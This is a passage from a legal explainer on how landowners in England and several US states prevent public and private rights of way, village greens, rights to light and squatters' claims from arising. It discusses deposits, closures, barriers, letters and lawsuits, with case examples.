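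An owner in this position can still win with evidence from within the 20 years, such as a dated photograph of a sign denying a public right of way. The deposit is still worth making for other parts of the land, because it covers every way across the land on the map, including any new routes people may start using later.

According to Suffolk, a deposit also does not defeat a claim based on documentary evidence. If somebody finds a historic record showing that the track was already a highway, the owner's recent intentions are irrelevant.

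### A separate statement for village greens

By 2011 the government was worried about how village green applications like the one in *Sunningwell* affected planning, and in 2013 Parliament gave English owners a way to protect themselves against such applications. Under section 15A of the *Commons Act 2006*, an owner can deposit a landowner statement, with a map, that ends any period in which people have used the land as of right for "lawful sports and pastimes". The section has applied fully in Wales since October 2018.

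The landowner statement takes effect without a later declaration. But if children are back on the field the day after the deposit, a new 20-year period can begin, and the owner should deposit another statement before that period ends.

A landowner statement can also help an owner who acts late. Suppose villagers have been playing on a field in England for 25 years and already qualify to register it as a green. If the owner deposits a statement, the villagers have one year to apply, known as a period of grace. The period is two years in Wales, according to Pembrokeshire County Council's *Common Land*. If nobody applies in time, the villagers' 25 years of use no longer count, and they need another 20.

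The statement may prompt the application that the owner fears, but without it the villagers face no deadline as long as they keep using the field. In England the planning system may protect him instead. Defra explains that, since April 2013, nobody can apply to register a green once a "trigger event" has occurred on the land, such as the first publicity for a planning application. The ban can end later, for instance if the planning application fails. An owner about to seek planning permission may therefore prefer not to alert the villagers with a statement first.

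Parliament has made landowner statements a little fairer to villagers by requiring notices on the land, which Staffordshire leaves up for 60 days. Highway deposits no longer need such notices. The difference makes some sense, because villagers who ignore a landowner statement can lose a claim they have already completed, whereas a late highway deposit doesn't affect a claim by walkers who have already used the route for 20 years.

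Many owners need both documents. If people walk along the edge of a field and fly kites in the middle, a highway declaration covers only the walking and a landowner statement covers only the kite flying. The owner can apply for both on form CA16, and the council can use the same map for both.

### What deposits do not do against a neighbour

An owner who has made every deposit and declaration on time can still find that the farmer next door has acquired a private right of way over the track. A highway declaration is evidence that the owner did not intend to dedicate a public way, and a private easement does not depend on dedication. Lord Scott explained in *Godmanchester* that long public use is evidence of dedication, which other evidence may disprove, whereas sufficiently long use of the right kind creates a private right of way.

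Under section 31, a deposit does not make the farmer's use contentious. The owner could try to argue that it does because it made his objection clear to everybody, but this would be difficult. The farmer cannot see the deposit from her tractor, and the English decisions on signs depend on what a reasonable user would have seen. Sending a letter of permission or putting up a sign addressed to vehicles would be easier than making that argument.

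### Registering an imaginary wall

It is harder for a landowner to stop a neighbour from gaining a right to light than a right to drive across the land, because light reaches the neighbour's window without any trespass to sue over or anyone to turn away. If light crosses the land to a window for 20 years without interruption, whoever owns the building acquires a right to it. According to RICS Property Journal, published by the surveyors' professional body, the building's owner may then be able to stop a development with an injunction or demand substantial damages.

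A landowner can prevent this by putting up something that blocks the light. The *Rights of Light Act 1959* lets the owner register a notice instead, and the law then treats the light as if a wall or screen had blocked it for a year.

The applicant can be a freeholder, a tenant with at least seven years left on the lease, or a lender who has taken possession. The procedure has three steps.

1. The applicant obtains a certificate from the Upper Tribunal. Normally the tribunal certifies that everyone likely to be affected has had adequate notice of the application.
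2. The applicant sends a copy of the certificate to the Chief Land Registrar with an application that identifies the land, the neighbour's building, and the position and size of the imaginary structure. The applicant can choose unlimited height.
3. The registrar enters the notice in the local land charges register, where a buyer of the land can find it.

In an exceptionally urgent case, the tribunal can certify that a temporary notice should go on the register before everyone affected has been told about it. The temporary notice lapses at the end of the period the tribunal sets, unless the owner first files a copy of a further certificate confirming that the affected people have been told.

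An ordinary notice lasts for one year from registration. During that year, the law treats everyone with an interest in the neighbouring building as knowing about the notice and accepting the obstruction, until one of them sues. This matters because people usually claim rights to light under the Prescription Act 1832, and an interruption, whether by a notice or a real wall, counts under that Act only if they have put up with it for a year.

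A neighbour who believes she has a right to light must therefore sue before the year ends. If she wins, the court can declare her right and order the registrar to cancel or change the notice. She cannot get damages in that action, and she has lost no light because nobody has built anything. If she does nothing, the law treats the imaginary wall as having stood for the full year and then come down. Any later claim under the 1832 Act requires a new 20-year period.

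The Act lets the neighbour count one extra year of light towards her right to sue. If her window has had light for nineteen and a half years when the owner registers the notice, she can sue as though it had had light for twenty and a half. An owner who waits until the last year or two to register may therefore be too late.

**Example – a side window and an empty plot**

Since June 2012, light has crossed an empty plot to reach the side window of a house. In June 2028 the owner of the plot registers a notice that counts as a wall of unlimited height along the boundary. The householder has had 16 years of light, or 17 with the extra year, which is short of the 20 she needs, so she has no right to defend. When the notice ends in June 2029, she has to start a new 20-year period.

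If her window had received light since June 2000, she would have 28 years of light and could sue, but she would have to do so before the notice ended in June 2029. If she waited until July, she would lose her claim under the 1832 Act.

A light obstruction notice is tougher on the neighbour than the Massachusetts notice, which lets a neighbour with a completed easement sue at once but does not take the easement away if she waits. The English neighbour loses her right to light unless she goes to court within a year, even though nobody has built a wall. Her main protection is the tribunal's certificate, which requires the owner to tell her before registering the notice. Walkers get no such warning when an owner deposits a highway declaration.

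Someone who misses the deadline may still have a right to light. isurv's *The right to light* explains that a person whose light has been blocked for over a year loses a claim under the 1832 Act but could still claim by another method, such as lost modern grant, the doctrine applied in *Dalton v Angus*. Even after the notice ends, the owner of the plot therefore has reason to check before building whether the house is old enough for such a claim, or whether an actual deed gives it a right to light.

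### Reform proposals still waiting

The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, proposed reforms in *Rights to Light* (2014). It had earlier suggested that long use should no longer create rights to light, but dropped the idea after hearing from the public. Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission outlines notice procedure in reforms to rights to light* reports that the commission instead recommended a new notice procedure and a statutory test for when courts may award damages in place of an injunction. The commission expected the government's final response within a year.

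Almost twelve years later, the government has not decided on the proposals. The Lord Chancellor's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations*, which covers the year to January 2026, lists them as under consideration, with no change since the previous year. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), published in June, gives their status as "Pending". An owner who hopes to build beside somebody's window would be unwise to wait for a new procedure if the window might reach its twentieth year in the meantime.

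## Closing or blocking the way

Owners can also physically interrupt a period of use by closing the way for a day or blocking it permanently. Neither step needs an official form, but the owner may have to prove years later that people noticed it.

### Closing for one day a year

Roman law let a wife use a short absence in a similar way. Under the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest written laws, a woman who lived with her husband for a full year could pass into his legal power, much as someone who possessed a movable thing for a year could become its owner. The jurist Gaius explained that she could prevent this by staying away for three nights each year, an absence lawyers call the *trinoctium*. The marriage continued, but a new one-year count began when she came home.

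English owners did something similar with paths. In *Trustees of the British Museum v Finnis* (1833), Patteson J told a jury that people could gain a right to cross land within a very few years if the owner let them cross it continually. He said that an owner who meant only to permit the crossing should do something to show it, and that the usual method was to "shut it up one day in every year". He believed that Lincoln's Inn, a society of barristers in London, did this.

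The closure works because, as Lord Bingham said in *Beresford*, shutting people out occasionally shows they are there by permission on the other days. In the House of Lords case *Regina (Godmanchester Town Council) v Secretary of State for the Environment* (2007), Lord Hoffmann quoted Patteson J's direction as a sign that judges were already considering the impression an owner gave the public.

He also cited two cases in which owners had kept their intentions to themselves. In *Barraclough v Johnson* (1838), Littledale J said that if an owner let people pass every day, declaring that he did not mean to dedicate the way would not be enough, and that he should have put up a gate or done something similar. In *R v Broke* (1859), a landowner accused of blocking a highway said he had told his servants to let only seafaring men and pilots use the path. Pollock CB held that these instructions made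 no difference unless the people using it knew about them.

An owner who locks the gate on a day when nobody comes has weak evidence that he closed the way, even if he does it every year. He should choose a day when people will find the gate locked, close every entrance, and leave a notice saying that the land is private and that he allows access on other days. A dated photograph of the locked gate and a note of anyone who turned back would help him prove the closure later.

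New York City's zoning rules expressly allow this kind of closure. The New York City Planning Commission's *Access and hours of public accessibility* (2007), which applies to one district, requires owners to keep most of the open areas there accessible to the public day and night. It lets owners close these areas for one day a year, on a January weekend that is not a holiday, "to preserve the private ownership of such areas". The rule does not specify which legal claim the closure guards against, so it shows that the practice exists but does not prove that it works. Closing on a January weekend also inconveniences few people, so few learn of the closure.

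To stop a path in England from becoming public, the owner does not have to close it every year. The owner need not show a lack of intention to dedicate the path throughout the 20 years, so one well-publicised closure during that period could be enough. But the 20 years are counted back from a future challenge, so nobody can know in advance which years will matter, and repeating the closure is safer.

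The first closure should also come early. A closure made after 25 years of unchallenged walking, like any late challenge, may only fix the date from which the walkers can prove their claim.

### Four months without walkers

In Cumbria, a landowner tried to rely on a gap in use that it had done nothing to bring about.

In January 2021 the county council made an order to add 18 footpaths and a bridleway across Hayton Wood to the definitive map. The public's right had come into question in 2010, so the relevant period was 1990 to 2010. The owner, Roxlena Ltd, accepted that people had used all the routes regularly in those years, except for about four months in 2001.

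Foot-and-mouth disease broke out that year, and on 28 February the council closed three existing public footpaths through the wood. It did not close the routes now in dispute, but many of them joined the closed paths, and walkers could reach some sections only by those paths. All but one person stopped using the disputed routes. Once the restrictions ended, people walked there as before until 2010.

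A planning inspector refused to confirm the order in April 2024. She found that nobody had interrupted the use, but she thought four months was too long a gap to disregard, so the public had not "actually enjoyed" the routes for the full 20 years that section 31 requires. She added that the owner could not have known during the gap that anyone was asserting a right.

The Ramblers' Association, a walkers' charity, challenged her decision and won in the High Court. Roxlena appealed and lost, as Lewison LJ explained in *Roxlena Limited v The Ramblers' Association* (2026).

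He relied on *Carr v Foster* (1842), in which the claimant had to show thirty years' use of a right but had not used it for two of those years. Lord Denman pointed out that the Prescription Act 1832 required use "without interruption", not "without intermission". Patteson J, who had directed the jury in *Finnis*, would not say that a gap of even seven years must defeat a claim, because the claimant might have had no occasion to use the right. Williams J defined an interruption as an obstruction and said there must be "an overt act, indicating that the right is disputed". Section 31 took its wording from the 1832 Act through a 1932 Act, so these rulings applied to Hayton Wood too.

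Lewison LJ held that the inspector should have looked back from 2010 over the whole 20 years, rather than considering what the owner could have known during the four months. Over those 20 years, the public walked in the wood for about eleven years, stayed away during an epidemic, and then walked there again for about nine. No reasonable owner looking back would have concluded that the public had given up its claim.

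The reason for the gap therefore mattered. In a 2017 case about the same wood, Kerr J had said that the cause of non-use "is not the issue". The Planning Inspectorate then revised its advice, telling inspectors that a three-month gap was unlikely to be short enough to ignore. Lewison LJ thought Kerr J's remarks and the revised advice had probably misled the inspector. The Inspectorate has since withdrawn that advice.

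Roxlena warned that under this approach even a ten-year gap would not defeat a claim if somebody could explain it. Lewison LJ replied that the High Court judge had not said this. A long gap is still evidence against the public, and under an 1884 decision, *Hollins v Verney*, a whole year without use defeats a claim unless the explanation is consistent with a continuing claim. When the gap occurs also matters. In *De Rothschild v Buckinghamshire County Council* (1957), people had used a way for 26 years until the government took over the land for a munitions factory in 1940. The way was still unused when the owner challenged the public's right in 1948, so the public could not show 20 years' use immediately before the challenge.

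Lewison LJ accepted eight propositions from the Ramblers' barrister, Tim Buley KC. In summary:

1. The law presumes that an owner has dedicated a way if the public has enjoyed it continuously for 20 years.
2. The public enjoys a way by using it, for example by walking on a footpath or by walking and riding on a bridleway.
3. The use must be as of right, which depends on how it appeared and not on what the users believed.
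4. There must be enough use to alert a reasonable owner, who is not an absentee, that the public is asserting a continuous right.
5. What counts is the use over the 20 years as a whole, not in any one part of them.
6. An intermission does not stop time running, but it is relevant to whether the use as a whole was enough.
7. Any explanation that would have been apparent to the owner helps to show whether the gap was consistent with the public's claim.
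8. An interruption is a separate matter and requires an obstruction, an overt act or an interference with the use.

The Court of Appeal sent the order back to the environment secretary, who must decide whether to confirm it, so the decision did not itself make the paths public. In *Roxlena Limited (Appellant) v R (on the application of Ramblers' Association)* (2026), the UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal on 29 July 2026 because the application raised no arguable point of law.

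Four months of an almost empty wood did not help Roxlena, because walkers had stayed away due to the disease and not because the owner had disputed their right. A single day's closure, with notices denying that the routes were public, would have been better evidence. Likewise, an owner whose path is closed by flooding or tree felling should not assume that the closure helps him. If he also wants to dispute the public's right, his notice should say so.

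American law makes a similar distinction. In his treatise *The Law Of Real Property and Other Interests In Land*, Tiffany explains that even a brief interruption by the landowner differs from a gap the user chooses, because it shows that the landowner did not acquiesce. But he also reports that an owner who occasionally stored lumber and carriages on a way did not prevent a right from arising, if the obstruction was only casual. An obstruction of that kind does not dispute the user's right to be there.

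### Why a barrier against an English neighbour may need a year

The one-year rule for blocked light also applies when an English owner blocks a neighbour's private route. Under section 4 of the Prescription Act 1832, the obstruction counts as an interruption only if the neighbour has "submitted to or acquiesced in" it for a full year after having notice of it.

Lord Hoffmann explained the reason for the one-year rule in the House of Lords. The Act counts the 20 years back from the lawsuit in which the claim comes into question. Without the rule, an owner could defeat any claim under the Act by blocking the way, even after fifty years of use. Some time would always pass between the barrier and the lawsuit, so the claimant could never show uninterrupted use up to the day she sued. The rule gives her a year to sue.

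The rule can also help somebody who has not quite completed 20 years. In *Flight v Thomas* (1840), the obstruction began after 19 years and 330 days, and the claim still succeeded.

**Example – a gate five weeks before the deadline**

A neighbour in England starts driving across a field on 1 June 2022. On 27 April 2042, after 19 years and 330 days, the owner locks a gate across her route. She sees it that day.

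| When she sues | Result under the 1832 Act |
|---|---|
| May 2042 | She fails, because 20 years have not passed |
| Between 1 June 2042 and 26 April 2043 | She can succeed, because 20 years have passed and she has not put up with the gate for a year |
| May 2043 | She fails, because the gate now counts as an interruption |

She has about 330 days to sue successfully, although she has not been able to drive across the field since April 2042. If the owner had locked the gate on 1 May 2041, she would have had no such opportunity, because she would have put up with the locked gate for a year before the 20 years ended. An owner relying on a barrier should therefore have it in place before the end of the nineteenth year.

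This result is hard to reconcile with Fry J's account of prescription, because the owner objected before the right was complete. The rule makes more sense for a neighbour who has used the route for decades and needs time to find a lawyer. Parliament could have protected her without also excusing the last 35 days for someone who had not completed the required period.

An owner who discovers the use in its final year may do better with a letter of permission. Section 4 delays only the effect of an interruption, and once the owner gives permission, later use is no longer as of right. Cutting the lock is also risky for the neighbour. She could say that she had not submitted to the gate, but the owner could reply that driving through it was use by force.

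If she had used the route for more than 20 years before the owner locked the gate, she could miss the deadline and still try to claim under lost modern grant, which does not require the 20 years to run right up to the lawsuit. In the example, her use ended 35 days short of 20 years, so she has to rely on the Act.

Walkers on a public path get no extra year. The House of Lords noted that the 1932 Act counted the 20 years back from the challenge to the public's right, not from the lawsuit, so delay in getting to court did not matter. If villagers had walked across the same field since 1 June 2022 and the owner locked them out on 27 April 2042, they would be 35 days short and the statutory presumption would fail at once.

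### A lock that the neighbour cut

American courts disagree about the legal effect of barriers that people ignore or remove. The Oregon Court of Appeals split over this question in *Garrett v. Mueller* (1996).

Colleen Rambo's neighbours, the Muellers, drove along an old road across her land in Klamath County. Their deed gave them an easement somewhere up the mountainside, which nobody had ever tried to locate, but they and the previous owners of their property thought it covered the old road. Their use of the road became adverse on 28 January 1982, the date of the sale contract that gave Rambo the right to keep others off it. They needed ten years of adverse use to gain a legal right to the road.

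Late in 1991 the neighbours fell out. The Muellers cut off the water that Rambo received from a spring on their land, and she put gates across the road. James Mueller opened the gates and drove through. On 6 January 1992 James Garrett, a member of Rambo's household, told Mueller he was trespassing. Rambo then put locks on the gates, and on 23 February Mueller cut one of them.

Warren held that the locks had interrupted the use, even though Mueller had cut one and, according to Garrett, had driven on the road again. Nobody could say exactly when the locks went on, but the judge thought it was probably before 28 January. The Muellers had to prove ten uninterrupted years by clear and convincing evidence, and they could not. Rambo could have avoided the uncertainty about the date by keeping a dated receipt for the padlocks.

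The court adopted a rule that Oliver Wendell Holmes had set out in Massachusetts in 1898. A railroad company had blocked a hole in the fence beside its track, and people soon tore the barrier down. Holmes held that a landowner "is not required to battle successfully for his rights". The owner need only assert them by an overt act that the claimant could sue over if she had an easement. Such an act shows that the owner has not acquiesced, even if it keeps no one out.

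Judge Edmonds, dissenting in *Garrett v. Mueller*, would have required the barrier to stop the use. He relied on the Restatement of 1944, under which an owner interrupts adverse use only by winning a lawsuit or by making the use stop, at least temporarily. The Muellers were still using the road when the ten years ended, so in his view they had earned their easement. He thought this rule would encourage owners to go to court, whereas the majority's rule left people unsure how small an obstruction would be enough.

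Edmonds also cited *Concerned Citizens v. State ex rel. Rhodes* (1991), in which the North Carolina Supreme Court had required an interruption to prevent the use. The landowner tried to keep the public off a road to a beach. It put up as many as 50 "no trespassing" signs, but people used the posts for firewood. When it laid a telephone pole across the road, people drove around it. A padlocked cable, eventually 200 feet long, also failed, as did locked gates and guards. The owner's agent asked at trial whether he was supposed to set up a tank or a machine gun. The public won, and the court treated their persistence as further evidence that their use was adverse.

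Warren's approach seems better. Under the North Carolina rule, the more determined a trespasser is, the stronger his claim becomes, and an owner who cannot afford a lawsuit has reason to build something harder to break. Under Holmes's rule, a user who thinks she has a right can ask a court to decide, which is also what Edmonds wanted. The two judges disagreed mainly about who should have to start the lawsuit. Edmonds had a fair point about certainty, but Holmes's test sets a limit by requiring the owner to do something that would wrong the user if she had an easement.

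### Ten years of posts and cables

South Carolina's highest court followed Oregon in Justice Burnett's *Pittman v. Lowther* (2005), although its test is a little different.

Harold Pittman lived in a former hunting lodge in Jasper County. He reached it by a road that crossed 168 feet of C. E. Lowther's land. He had built another driveway over his own land around 1980, but the old road was closer to town. From around 1982, Lowther set posts and cables across the old road. Pittman drove around them or pushed them down, and Lowther put them back. Lowther also ploughed the road every year and sometimes sowed it with rye. When Pittman uprooted some small trees and scraped the road with his tractor, Lowther reported him to the police.

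The trial judge gave Pittman an easement based on twenty years' use, but two higher courts ruled for Lowther. Burnett wrote that requiring owners to do more than put up fences and cables would encourage wrongful or even violent behaviour. Verbal threats can also interrupt the use if they make clear that the owner does not acquiesce.

His opinion leaves unclear whether a barrier must actually interrupt the use. He quoted Holmes, who said a barrier need not keep anybody out, but his own test refers to overt acts that cause the use to stop, "no matter how brief". He found that Lowther had made Pittman stop briefly. The only pause the opinion describes lasted four or five months in 1992, while a friend tried to settle the dispute. A South Carolina owner whose barrier never delayed anyone could rely on Holmes's reasoning, but the claimant would point to the word "stop" in the test. Lowther's case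 was strong because he kept replacing the barriers for about ten years.

### A fence that lasted a few days

In Maine, a fence that stood for only a few days was enough to interrupt public use, as Justice Jabar held in *Cedar Beach/Cedar Island Supporters, Inc. v. Gables Real Estate LLC* (2016).

The public had walked down Cedar Beach Road for decades to reach two beaches. Sometime between 1978 and 1980, the Haley family, who had a written right of way over the road, put two six-foot pieces of chain-link fence across it. Within days a man drove a pickup truck through the fence. In 2011 a later owner of the road blocked it, and members of the public sued. The trial court found that the public had used the road continuously from 1959 to 1987 and granted an easement. It disregarded the fence because the Haleys did not own the road.

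The Maine Supreme Judicial Court reversed that decision. It held that the Haleys were entitled to protect their own right of way, and that a single act showing a lack of acquiescence interrupts a claim. Tiffany says that an interruption by a third party is generally irrelevant, because it does not show what the landowner thought. The Haleys were an exception because they had their own right in the road. A stranger who put up the same fence would probably not have protected the owner.

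The court accepted one fence as proof that the Haleys objected, but did not accept one man driving through it as proof that the public was claiming a right. Jabar justified this difference by Maine's tradition of letting people use private land for recreation. Courts there presume that such use is by permission, so that owners do not feel they have to shut people out. The public must show adverse use throughout the twenty years, and one or two incidents over decades are not enough. A neighbour claiming a private easement does not face that presumption.

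The uncertain date of the fence could have mattered more in a different case. If the Haleys built it in 1980, the public had by then used the road for more than twenty years, starting in 1959. The court did not discuss this, but those years would not have saved the claim, because the public had not proved that its use was adverse.

An earlier barrier on the same road did not count against walkers. A previous owner had hung a low chain across the entrance to keep vehicles out, and people stepped over it or walked around the posts. He welcomed them, so neither the chain nor the stepping over it showed that walking was disputed. An owner who wants to stop both drivers and walkers needs a barrier that obstructs both, or a clear notice that the chain applies to both.

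### How much of a barrier is enough

The table sets out what an owner has to show in each place. It applies only if the right was not already complete when the barrier went up.

| Place and right | How long it must stand | How visible it must be | What happens if people get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, public path | Section 31 sets no minimum | People using the path must be able to notice it | It may not interrupt the use, but can still show that the owner did not intend to dedicate the path |
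| England, private right under the 1832 Act | One year, unless the claimant successfully sues first | The year starts when the claimant has notice | The claimant may not have submitted to it, but later use may be by force |
| Oregon | No minimum | It must assert the owner's right to the user | It still interrupts the use |
| South Carolina | Any stop is enough, however brief | It must show the user that the owner does not acquiesce | It counts if it made the user stop briefly, and perhaps otherwise |
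| Maine, public use | A few days were enough | It must clearly show a lack of acquiescence | It still interrupts the use |
| North Carolina | Long enough to stop the use | Visibility alone is not enough | It does not interrupt the use, and the evasion may help the claimant |

Even a barrier that stops the use may not legally interrupt it if the owner acts in secret. Tiffany reports an Oregon decision that an owner who secretly destroyed a user's water equipment had not interrupted the use. He doubts the reasoning, because the user would soon discover that the water had stopped. But she might blame a storm or a vandal and not realize that the owner disputed her right. An owner who blocks a ditch or a track should make clear who did it and why.

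## Protesting in writing and going to court

An owner who wants neither to permit a use nor to block it can tell the user to stop. In England, a clear letter sent in time can prevent an easement. Many American courts have required more than words. Even in England, a demand to leave has not been enough against somebody who occupies the land, and the owner may have to sue.

### What a letter does to an English easement

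In *Newnham v Willison* (1987), Kerr LJ said that use is no longer "without force" once the user knows that the owner objects. In that case, solicitors' correspondence about obstructions on the route was enough. But Estates Gazette's *PP 2001/45* (2001) said the authority for this rule was "rather thin" until the High Court decided *Smith v Brudenell-Bruce*.

The rule mattered again in the High Court's *Mohammed Sheraz Akhtar v Mohammed Ali Khan* (2024). The Akhtar family owned a building and yard in Coventry, and the Khan brothers had run a restaurant next door. After a fire closed the restaurant in 2016, the Khans got planning permission for a new restaurant with flats above it, on condition that residents could park in the Akhtars' yard. Mohammed Ali Khan claimed a right to park there based on at least twenty years' use.

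The Akhtars had sent a "cease and desist" letter by recorded delivery and then by ordinary post. According to Property Law UK, Judge Richard Williams found that Khan had received it and that its clear terms made any later parking contentious. The judge added that the letter would have had this effect even if Khan had never received it, because the Akhtars had made a reasonable and proportionate attempt to protest by posting it twice.

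The judge did not need that last point to decide the case, and it is hard to reconcile with Kerr LJ's test, which depends on what the user knows. It is consistent with the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Taylor* that an owner can rely on signs that vandals have removed. But a neighbour who never receives a letter has no reason to think anything has changed, so an owner is safer keeping proof of delivery than relying on the judge's remark.

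A written protest can be effective even if it gets the law wrong. The First-tier Tribunal's *Geoffrey Bewley & Ors v John Godfrey Russell & Anor* (2026) concerned parking on a private road near Bognor Regis. In May 2022 the road's owners, John and Paula Russell, served their neighbours with a "Statutory Statement of Intent" under a "Private Roads Act 1988", which does not exist. They also warned in the document that the parking bays would be removed in 28 days and that anyone who parked there afterwards would be trespassing. Both sides accepted that the document made later parking contentious.

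The Russells told the tribunal that they had permitted the parking since 2004, but their notice had not mentioned withdrawing permission, and no earlier letter or minutes recorded that they had given it. Judge Ewan Paton was not satisfied that they had ever expressly given permission. An owner who has allowed a use and now wants it to stop should say in the letter that the permission has ended, or the letter may look like a first complaint about trespassing.

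### Letters that come after twenty years

In one Wiltshire case, the landowners' letters were clear but late. Estates Gazette's *Smith v Brudenell-Bruce and another* records that the trustees of an estate sold Smith a derelict cottage in 1975, with a right to use the eastern track. He also used the western track, to walk his dog in the forest and to drive to Marlborough. The trustees did not object, and in 1996 they told another householder that they turned "a blind eye" to local people using it. After falling out with Smith over something else, they wrote in September and October 1998 that the western track was closed to his whole household. He kept using it and sued in February 2000.

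Smith's claim under the Prescription Act 1832 failed because his use had been contentious between the second letter and the lawsuit. But he won under the doctrine of lost modern grant, because he already had 23 years of use before the letters.

Textbook writers are less sure that a letter defeats a claim under the Act. The First-tier Tribunal's *John Gordon Irwin & Anor v John Graham Sykes & Anor* (2025) cites two leading textbooks, Megarry & Wade and Gale, for the view that a protest does not stop time running under the Act unless something also interrupts the use, so a neighbour who carried on for twenty years despite a letter might still have a claim. *Smith* seems the better guide, because use under the Act must be as of right as well as uninterrupted. An owner who wants to avoid the argument can also lock a gate and keep it locked for a year.

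Walsall council waited even longer than the trustees. isurv's *Webb v Walsall Metropolitan Borough Council* explains that Webb had driven across the council's car park to his garage since 1981, and the council did not demand that he stop until 2009. The Adjudicator to the Land Registry upheld his right of way. Between 1982 and 1984 the council had offered him a licence to cross outside working hours, but he had ignored its letters. BP's letters in *Buckler* gave permission, but the council's may not have, because the council made an offer and waited for an answer. A plain refusal at any time before 2001 would probably have stopped Webb from gaining the right.

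### Why American courts have wanted more than words

In *Construction Co. v. Ditch Co.* (1902), a dispute over irrigation water, Oregon's highest court held that "mere denials of the right, complaints, remonstrances, or prohibitions of user" do not prevent a right from arising. The owner must also disturb the use in a way the user could sue over. Warren relied on that case in *Garrett v. Mueller*. Under this rule, telling James Mueller he was trespassing did not stop the ten-year period from running, but padlocking the gates did.

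One reason for the rule is that a person with a valid easement can sue over a locked gate but not over a letter of protest, because the letter takes nothing from her. If letters were enough, an owner could cast doubt on her right without giving her grounds to sue. The Massachusetts and Connecticut statutes on notices solve this by treating a notice as a disturbance she can sue over. The reason is also weaker where a claimant can ask a court to declare her right, as the citizens' association did in *Concerned Citizens*.

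Judge Edmonds, dissenting in *Garrett*, gave another reason. He thought that whether a use is hostile depends on the user's attitude, not the owner's intent. A neighbour who reads a letter forbidding her to cross and drives across anyway has shown the hostility the law requires, so the letter helps her claim.

That argument is harder to make where courts also require acquiescence. The California Supreme Court's *Alta Land & Water Co. v. Hancock* (1890) described adverse use as use with the owner's "knowledge and acquiescence", and an owner who forbids the use every January is not acquiescing. Yet under a passage from *Sevier v. Locher* (1990), reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, an owner in California can interrupt the use only by pursuing a lawsuit to judgment or making the use stop in some other way. A letter therefore interrupts the use only if the neighbour obeys it.

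South Carolina's rule is closer to England's, because the court in *Pittman v. Lowther* accepted that clear verbal threats can interrupt a use. But Lowther had also put up barriers, so the case does not show that a letter alone would be enough.

Requiring written proof of an objection makes sense because anyone can claim, decades later, to have told a neighbour to keep off. This is also the best argument for requiring an act, such as padlocking a gate, but a dated letter with a postal receipt is at least as easy to prove. The English rule also lets an owner object without a confrontation, which was one of the Court of Appeal's reasons in *Winterburn* for not requiring owners to sue.

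### Why a protest does not stop an occupier

A letter that would prevent an easement under English law may have no effect on a squatter's claim to the land. The leading case is *Mount Carmel Investments v Thurlow* (1988), which Estates Gazette reports as *Mount Carmel Investments Ltd v Smee and another*.

Squatters had occupied a mews property in Kensington since October 1970. In January 1981 solicitors for Mount Carmel, which owned it, wrote to tell them to leave by 28 February. The squatters' solicitors replied that the company had no right to recover the property. Mount Carmel did not sue until 28 February 1983, about four months after the squatters had completed twelve years of occupation. The Court of Appeal held that the company's letter had not stopped the limitation period from running. The company also lost the damages that the trial judge had awarded for trespass between January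 1981 and October 1982, because its right to them ended when it lost its title.

An easement depends on the character of the use, and a clear objection changes that character. Under the Limitation Act 1980, by contrast, an occupier needed twelve years' possession without the owner's consent. A demand to leave confirms that the owner does not consent, and the occupier is still in the house. Nicholls LJ thought it obvious that receiving such a demand does not end a householder's possession.

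The Court of Appeal's *Markfield Investments Ltd v Evans* (2000) lists four things that do end adverse possession:

- the occupier leaves
- the occupier acknowledges the owner's title in writing
- the owner grants the occupier a tenancy or licence, even one that the occupier did not request
- the owner physically re-enters the land.

Mount Carmel might therefore have done better to give the squatters permission to stay, as BP did in *Buckler*. The squatters' solicitors would probably have tried to defeat that permission by plainly rejecting it.

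These cases applied the law as it stood before the Land Registration Act 2002. Under that Act, the owner of most registered land now gets notice of an occupier's application and can object.

### Which claim to bring

Owners who go to court can choose between several claims, and often combine them.

- A claim in trespass seeks damages from someone who enters or uses the land without a right.
- Ejectment, or a claim for possession, removes someone who is occupying the land.
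- A declaration states whether the user has a right. In American courts, an action to quiet title does a similar job.
- An injunction orders the user to stop.

A trespass claim is suitable against a neighbour who drives across a field, because she does not occupy any land from which a court could remove her. The owner should normally ask for a declaration and an injunction as well as damages. Under the Restatement rule that Edmonds favoured, a lawsuit interrupts the use only if the court determines that the use has no legal justification, and an award of damages for one afternoon's parking might not settle that. In *Akhtar* the family sought damages for trespass and nuisance, and injunctions to keep the Khans off the property, stop the parking and have a container removed, which the family said had stood in the yard since 2008 or 2009.

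Money is sometimes a better remedy than an injunction. The Russells bought their private road for £10,000 in 2004, while a developer was building on land that had no right of way over it. They sued him for a declaration, an injunction and damages, but later granted him a right of way and pursued only the damages. In 2006 a judge awarded them £50,000. The lawsuit did not affect their other neighbours, who kept parking on the road. Suing one user will probably not stop the others' use from counting towards a legal right.

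### Whether filing or judgment stops the clock

A lawsuit can take longer than the period of use that creates a right, so the outcome can depend on whether that period stops running when the owner files or only when the owner wins, as *Alta Land* shows.

In the spring of 1876 a squatter named Burton moved onto 80 acres of John Hancock's land in San Bernardino County, believing it belonged to the government. He dug a channel and diverted all of East Twin Creek to irrigate his plot. Another squatter, Stones, settled next to him in 1877 and began using a quarter of the water. Hancock sued for ejectment in July 1881 and won in August 1885. After an appeal, he recovered the land in August 1887.

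By then the squatters had used the land and water for eleven years, in a state where five years were enough to gain a legal right. They had also parted with whatever water rights they had. The Alta Land and Water Company acquired these rights, knowing about the lawsuit, and claimed seven eighths of the creek.

Justice Fox rejected the claim in 1890. He accepted that the squatters' use had been continuous for eleven years, but held that the lawsuit had interrupted it just before the first five years ended and that they could gain no right while the case was pending. Hancock had sued only for the land, but his suit also protected the water because the right to use the water belonged to the land.

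July 1881 seems to be slightly more than five years after the spring of 1876, but the trial court found that five years had not passed, and the appeals court accepted that finding.

Fox also held that the squatters' use had not been adverse to Hancock's water right. They had used the water to improve his own land, so he had no separate reason to sue over the water. If they had carried the water elsewhere for five years after he had notice, he might have lost the right.

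It seems right that the period should stop running when a lawsuit is filed. Hancock could not control how long the courts took, and if the period had kept running, the squatters could have won the land by appealing until the five years were over. But the owner has to keep the case moving. In *Yorba v. Anaheim Union* (1953), the Supreme Court of California wrote that a lawsuit ordinarily interrupts the period, whichever side files it, and that time stays stopped while the case is "actively pending". Together with the passage from *Sevier*, this suggests that filing protects the owner only provisionally and that the owner should carry the case through to judgment.

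English courts reach a similar result for possession claims. In *Buckler*, Dillon LJ explained that an owner who sues in the eleventh year can still enforce a judgment given after the twelfth.

### If the owner drops, settles or fails to enforce the case

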